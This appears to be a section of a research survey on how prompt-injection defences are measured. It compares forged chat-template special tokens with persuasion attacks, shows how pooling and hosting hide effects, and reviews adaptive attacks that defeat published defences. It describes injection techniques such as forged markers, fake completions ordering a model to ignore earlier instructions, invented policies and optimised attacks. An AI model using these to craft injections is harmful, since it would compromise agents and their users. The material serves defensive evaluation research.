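Zhan and colleagues compared special and ordinary tokens on Llama-3.1-8B. Re-encoding lowered the success rate of forged markers from 98.2% to 39.7%. The plain-text version succeeded in 51.6% of cases, and re-encoding can't change that rate because it contains no markers to re-encode.

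| Share of cases with forged markers | Pooled rate without re-encoding | Pooled rate with re-encoding | Reduction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6% | 51.6% | 0.0 |
| One tenth | 56.3% | 50.4% | 5.9 |
| Half | 74.9% | 45.7% | 29.3 |
| All | 98.2% | 39.7% | 58.5 |

These figures are illustrative, and no published benchmark has exactly this mixture. The model, the defence and the attacks are the same in every row, yet the defence appears useless in the first and very effective in the last. Evaluators could report that re-encoding removed 39% of successful attacks if half the cases were forged, but 10% if a tenth were.

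The mix of forged and plain cases can also change which of two defences looks better. A hypothetical second defence might have no effect on forged markers but lower the success rate of plain attacks from 51.6% to 30%. If half the cases were forged, the pooled attack success rate would be 64.1% with the second defence and 45.7% with re-encoding, so re-encoding would look better. If a tenth were forged, the rates would be 36.8% and 50.4%, and the second defence would look better. The order changes when about 27% of cases are forged, and benchmark authors may have set the share of forged cases without thinking about it.

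Pooling can hide small effects completely. On Qwen3-8B, re-encoding lowered the success rate of the same kind of forgery by only 9.5 points. If a tenth of a benchmark's cases were forged, that would change the pooled rate by about one point. Zhan and colleagues found that results for identical prompts run twice in the same experiment could differ by up to 1.4 points, so a tester would probably conclude that re-encoding had no effect.

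The plain-text attack in this example includes labels such as "System:", so its success rate doesn't measure persuasion alone. The 39.7% figure also applies only to an attacker who keeps using the same markers. An attacker who searched for better spellings regained most of the lost success on this model, so the reductions in the table are the best case for re-encoding.

### Errors in both directions

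Besides pooling, scores can mislead because they also depend on the software around the model, and published scores seldom come with a description of it.

A benchmark score can credit a model with robustness that comes from its tokenizer. Suppose a company tests Llama-3.1-8B on a server that re-encodes untrusted text and reports that forged templates succeed 39.7% of the time. A second company runs the same model on vLLM with default settings, which let forged markers through as special tokens. The same attack would then succeed 98.2% of the time. If the report named only the model, the second company would have no reason to expect the difference.

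A benchmark can also make a model look safe by never testing forgery. In InjecAgent, the plain instruction and the plain dialogue each succeeded against GLM-4.5 in at most 0.1% of cases. When written in GLM-4.5's own template, the instruction succeeded in 57.3% of cases and the dialogue in 71.5%. A developer who saw only the plain results might reasonably decide that the model needed no further protection.

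Other tests can overstate the danger. Zhan and colleagues gave their models forged special tokens, but a production server may never convert an attacker's text into those tokens. Some hosted services reject text that contains a marker, and the researchers exclude such services from their threat model. The attack behind the 98.2% can't happen in an application on one of those services. Edelman and colleagues' findings with unescaped tool results may overstate the danger in a similar way.

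#### Hosted models

When a company hosts the model, a tester often can't tell which of these errors applies. *ChatInject* tested all its models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to other companies' servers. Together AI hosted Qwen, gpt-oss and Llama, while Z.AI, Moonshot and xAI hosted their own models. Comparing Z.AI's GLM-4.5 with Moonshot's Kimi-K2, for example, therefore also means comparing two hosts, which may encode forged markers differently.

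Zhan and colleagues' forged template succeeded in 84.8% of direct-harm cases on Qwen3-8B. They compare this with a rate of 65.9% from *ChatInject* and note that the hosted service's tokenization can't be observed. The host may have split or removed some of the markers, which could explain the lower rate.

The two figures, however, come from different attacks and different models. The 65.9% is for Qwen3-235B-A22B, which has nearly thirty times as many parameters as the model with the 84.8% figure. It is also for the persuasive dialogue rather than a short forged block, and it covers data-stealing cases as well as direct harm. Any of these differences could account for the 19-point gap, so the comparison can't show how much hidden tokenization contributed, if at all.

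The same caution applies when the numbers agree. On GLM-4.5, both studies report 71.5%, which Zhan and colleagues describe as a match. But the *ChatInject* figure is again for the dialogue, and its bare instruction in a template succeeded in 57.3% of cases. The results still hint that Z.AI's server passed the markers to the model as special tokens. When Zhan and colleagues split the markers on their own server, their attack succeeded in only 11.1% of direct-harm cases, far below both hosted results.

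Grok-2 is a more doubtful case. Its template raised the instruction's success rate in InjecAgent by only 1.2 points, which *ChatInject* attributes to the template's single separator and plain-word role names. That explanation is sensible, but a host that re-encoded or removed the separator could produce the same result. OpenRouter stopped offering Grok-2 during the study, but the model's weights are public, so running it on a server where the token ids are visible could settle the question.

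## How to test and report the two classes separately

A tester who runs an open model can choose the token ids directly and compare special tokens with ordinary ones. Choosing the ids directly can introduce errors. For example, a faulty encoder can change the text along with the tokens, and an unfinished answer can look like a failed attack. Published studies have used or recommended precautions against most of these errors.

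### Checks on every case

The experiments on the identity gap used three versions of each prompt, all with the same characters: one with special tokens, one with split markers, and a length-matched one that keeps the special tokens. Zhan and colleagues ran seven checks on every case before generating any output.

| Check | Error that it rules out |
|---|---|
| Each prompt decodes to the intended text | The encoder altered some characters |
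| The special-token and split versions decode to identical bytes | The two versions differ in content |
| The untrusted text in the split version has no special tokens | Some markers stayed whole |
| All versions have the same tokens outside the untrusted text | Tokens merged across the boundary |
| The special-token version has special tokens in the untrusted text | The tokenizer has no special token for these markers |
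| The length-matched version has them too | This version is a second copy of the split version |
| The length-matched and split versions have equal token counts | Prompt length explains the difference |

Every case passed. The check for leftover special tokens is especially useful with the standard tokenizer option, which leaves many tool-protocol tokens whole without raising an error. The check that special tokens are present guards against comparing two prompts that contain none and reporting that special tokens make no difference.

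Automated attacks need a further check because an optimiser that works on tokens can choose a sequence that encoding ordinary text would never produce. If an attacker posts the decoded text on a web page, the server may encode it as different tokens. Hofer and colleagues therefore decoded and re-encoded each candidate and rejected it if the tokens changed.

### Comparing the same cases in pairs

Some attacks are harder than others, so it is best to run each case in both versions and compare the outcomes. Here is an invented example with 20 cases.

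| | Succeeds with ordinary tokens | Fails with ordinary tokens |
|---|---|---|
| **Succeeds with special tokens** | 8 | 8 |
| **Fails with special tokens** | 1 | 3 |

The attack succeeds in 16 cases (80%) with special tokens and 9 (45%) with ordinary ones, a gap of 35 percentage points. The outcome is the same either way in 11 cases. The exact McNemar test, which Zhan and colleagues used, depends only on the other nine.

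Let *b* be the number of cases that succeed only with special tokens and *c* the number that succeed only with ordinary tokens. If the encoding made no difference, each of these cases would be equally likely to fall into either group, like a coin toss. The p-value is:

p = 2 × min(Pr[X ≤ *b*], Pr[X ≥ *b*])

Here X is the number of heads in *b* + *c* fair tosses. In the example, *b* is 8 and *c* is 1. Nine tosses have 512 possible sequences, of which nine have exactly eight heads and one has nine heads. The p-value is therefore 2 × 10/512, or about 0.039, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05.

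### Repeated runs

A single changed outcome could reverse that conclusion. If one of the eight attacks that worked only with special tokens had failed, *b* would be 7 and the p-value would rise to 0.070.

Such changes are common even at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token. vLLM processes requests in batches, and the makeup of a batch affects the order of arithmetic operations, which changes the rounding. Zhan and colleagues saw 0.8% to 23.7% of individual outcomes change between identical runs, depending on how close the success rate was to 50%. They ran each comparison three to five times and accepted a gap only if it was significant in every run.

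This rule is strict, and small gaps can fail it by chance. For direct harm on Qwen3-8B, the researchers drew three samples of 400 cases, and the gap passed in only one of them, so a tester with a single sample could have reported either result. They then ran all 510 cases three times and found a gap of 7.1 points, which was significant each time.

They also repeated the comparison on 200 cases with Hugging Face's Transformers library, whose output doesn't vary between runs. The gap on Llama-3.1-8B was 55.0 points with Transformers and 55.2 with vLLM, so the serving software didn't cause it.

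A non-significant difference does not prove that two conditions have the same effect. To show that the extra tokens barely affected the attack, Zhan and colleagues tested whether the tokens' effect was reliably smaller than half the difference between the special-token and split versions. It was reliably smaller in six of the eight combinations of model and attack type. In the other two, both on Qwen3-8B, 400 cases were too few to tell.

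The researchers fixed the conditions, sample size and tests before the runs. For each follow-up experiment, they also decided beforehand which result would count against their claim. This prevents a tester from choosing the analysis that gives the most striking result.

### Unfinished answers

A model that reasons at length may reach its token limit before it calls a tool, and the output then counts as a failed attack. If this happens more often with one version of the prompt than another, the limit can create or hide a gap between their measured success rates.

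With a limit of 1,536 tokens, Seed-OSS-36B failed to finish 11.8% of its outputs in the special-token version. Zhan and colleagues raised the limit to 4,096, and the gap grew from 54.4 to 58.6 points. In the final results, fewer than 6% of outputs in any version were unfinished. Excluding the affected pairs either left a gap unchanged or widened it by at most 1.4 points.

### Measures with no room to move

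A measure that starts near its maximum can hide a large effect. This happened when Deng and colleagues split the markers and the probability of the attacker's tool call barely changed. When Zhan and colleagues repeated the measurement, the starting probability was above 99% in every selected case on Qwen3-8B, but in only about half of the selected cases on Llama-3.1-8B.

Log odds, the logarithm of the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, have no upper limit. In log odds, the average probability drops by about 4.3 on Qwen3-8B and 2.8 on Llama-3.1-8B, so the drop is larger on Qwen3-8B, which had seemed unaffected. A change in log odds may not affect what an agent does, which is a reason to also count successful attacks in complete runs.

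The opposite problem occurs when an attack rarely works even without a defence. In AgentDojo's travel environment, forged special tokens succeeded against Seed-OSS-36B in only 2.4% of cases, so no defence could have lowered the rate by more than 2.4 points. Zhan and colleagues set a minimum success rate of 10% in advance for their AgentDojo experiments, but applied it to the combined rate across all environments in a run. They therefore still reported the travel result, which is weak evidence of how much the model relies on special tokens.

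### What to report with a success rate

Zhan and colleagues recommend that researchers studying template attacks publish the token ids alongside the text, and that evaluators judge defences by the ids that reach the model. Without the ids, a reader can't tell whether a low success rate is due to the model or to a server that split the markers.

They also describe their serving setup, including the vLLM version, numerical precision, token limits and whether reasoning was on. These details can matter as much as the choice of model. For example, turning off reasoning widened the gap on Qwen3-8B from 8 to 50 points.

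Damianakis and Psounis recommend that every benchmark publish the share of its templates in each of their six classes, and that every evaluation report the same breakdown for its attacks. In Open-Prompt-Injection, for example, a benchmark often used to test defences, all 19 templates contain instruction manipulation and 84% contain structural spoofing, but none contains social engineering or scenario framing. A good score on it is therefore no evidence that a model resists persuasion.

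They also want benchmarks to include several distinct templates for each class, as well as attacks that people developed against a live defence. Only two of the thirteen benchmarks they labelled cover all six classes with real injections, and those two have just 154 and 20 templates. But class shares can't replace token ids, because structural spoofing includes plain labels as well as forged markers.

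#### Performance on harmless tasks

A defence can lower the attack success rate by making the model worse at everything. Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* that the usual check for this is too weak. StruQ and SecAlign's developers used a language model to judge answers from the defended and undefended models against those of an older OpenAI model. The two had similar win rates, which the developers took as evidence that the defence did no harm. But two models can beat a weak opponent equally often and still differ in quality, or both be poor.

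Jia and colleagues instead compared the defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the original. The judge preferred StruQ's answers over the original's only 21.6% of the time, and SecAlign's 36.4%. On seven ordinary language tasks with known answers, the average score fell from 0.65 to 0.54 with StruQ and 0.48 with SecAlign.

Jia and colleagues recommend reporting a detector's false alarms and missed attacks separately, because the area under the curve (AUC), which researchers often report, doesn't show whether the detector's threshold for raising an alarm is sensible. The AUC measures how well a detector ranks injected texts above clean ones. Meta's PromptGuard had an AUC of 0.92 on one benchmark but flagged 89% of clean texts. Another detector, Attention Tracker, had a perfect AUC of 1.00 on a second benchmark but missed 69% of injections.

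### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Even with all these precautions, results from a fixed set of attacks can mislead. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The study adapted its attacks to each defence, using reinforcement learning, automated search, gradient-based methods and human attackers. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

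| Defence | How it works | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks parts of the prompt by source | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the tool result | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model on pairs of answers | 2% | 96% |

All three results are from AgentDojo. Against StruQ, the attack trained by reinforcement learning succeeded in every case.

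The successful attacks included both forgery and persuasion. Against StruQ and similar training-based defences, the automated attacker mostly imitated a system prompt. The published example against Prompt Sandwiching invents an access rule that makes the attacker's task look like a necessary first step, and the example against ProtectAI's detector cites a made-up company policy. These examples suggest that attackers use whichever class a defence handles badly. However, Nasr and colleagues don't report separate success rates for forgery and persuasion. They also found that the same kinds of attack worked with and without the prompt-based defences, so a defence doesn't always make attackers switch classes.

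Readers can't use the rates to rank the defences because the benchmarks differed. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attackers plenty of computing power, and in some tests the attackers saw a detector's confidence scores. The results therefore show that determined attackers can break these defences, but not how much effort a typical attacker would need.

Jia and colleagues tested StruQ and SecAlign with attacks adapted to the defences' delimiters. Both defences filter out those delimiters, so the attacks used similar ordinary tokens instead. The table gives the average score on the attacker's task, from 0 to 1, on Open-Prompt-Injection.

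| Attack | StruQ, fixed | StruQ, adapted | SecAlign, fixed | SecAlign, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten fake completion with an order to ignore earlier instructions | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Optimised with GCG | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.46 |

Imitated delimiters raised the score of the optimised attack by about 0.2 against both defences, although the researchers ran that attack on only 50 cases. The delimiters helped the handwritten attack slightly against StruQ and not at all against SecAlign. On the undefended model, they lowered its score from 0.52 to 0.31. Jia and colleagues suggest that the score fell because the adapted attack was too long, with about twice as many tokens as the original. The experiment had no length-matched version, so it can't separate the effect of the delimiters from that of length.

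An adapted attack can fail because the tester adapted it badly. Jia and colleagues ask developers to try their best to break their own defences. Nasr and colleagues write that even a thorough evaluation can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

People are still useful for this work. On a selected set of defences and scenarios, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. That comparison favours the humans, because a success by any one of them counted for the whole group.

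### What a fixed set of forged markers can show

A fixed set is right for measuring the identity gap because the text must be the same in every version. It can also show that a server lets forged markers through as special tokens or that a defence fails against a known attack.

A test that uses one fixed set of markers can't show how well a defence will hold up against someone who changes them. Zhan and colleagues tried between 115 and 133 alternative spellings per model against re-encoding. On Llama-3.1-8B, every spelling that only altered the marker's characters succeeded in 50% to 59% of trial cases, so a tester who stopped there would have thought re-encoding blocked about half of all attacks. The best alternative of any kind came close to the undefended success rate. The researchers also tested the best alternative on new cases, which matters because the top score among more than a hundred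 candidates may be partly luck.

Attacks developed on one model can also make another look safer than it is. Hofer and colleagues found that injections optimised on small open models didn't work on GPT-5, while a search aimed at GPT-5 itself succeeded about 5% of the time.

### What developers disclose

Developers publish their own test results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. These reports have become more detailed, but they mostly classify prompt injection attacks by features other than how the attacker builds the text.

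Anthropic's February 2026 card separates results by type of agent, number of attempts and whether safeguards were on, according to VentureBeat. In one set of figures, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. These figures are useful for judging the risk from a persistent attacker, but they don't separate forged markers from persuasion. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 doesn't separate results by type of agent, according to the same article.

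Later summaries from Anthropic are less specific. In its card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic calls the model its most robust to date on an external benchmark for indirect prompt injection. The summary of the card for Anthropic's Opus 5 likewise lists prompt injection robustness as a single topic. Such summaries can obscure declines in robustness as well as the mix of attacks. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections, which the card reported inconspicuously under a reassuring headline. The analysis notes that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 shows similar declines.

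OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers three models, Sol, Terra and Luna. An August update separates direct from indirect injection, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks written by GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to find weaknesses. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. These categories describe how an attack reaches the model, and text arriving by either route can contain forged markers, persuasion or both. The 3.77% rate therefore doesn't show whether Sol handles forged markers or persuasion worse.

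*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind continuously runs a suite of adaptive attacks against past, current and future versions of Gemini. This addresses the main criticism of fixed tests. The abstract presents the attacks as one suite, without distinguishing forgery from persuasion. Google's tests may have changed since the paper was published.

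None of the figures above separates forged markers from persuasion or identifies the tokens that the models received, which outsiders can't observe.

### What competitions disclose

Public competitions produce more varied attacks, but their results usually show which defence failed, not why. In the competition that Nasr and colleagues organised, more than 500 participants found 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting and 178 against Prompt Sandwiching. These totals don't separate forgery from persuasion, and readers can't use them to compare the two defences without knowing the number of attempts against each.

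Researchers can add some of this detail later if the organisers release the submissions. Damianakis and Psounis could measure the mix of techniques in LLMail-Inject because its texts are public. They couldn't do this for the largest collection they mention, more than 40 million raw submissions to the Gandalf game from the security company Lakera, because that collection is still private.
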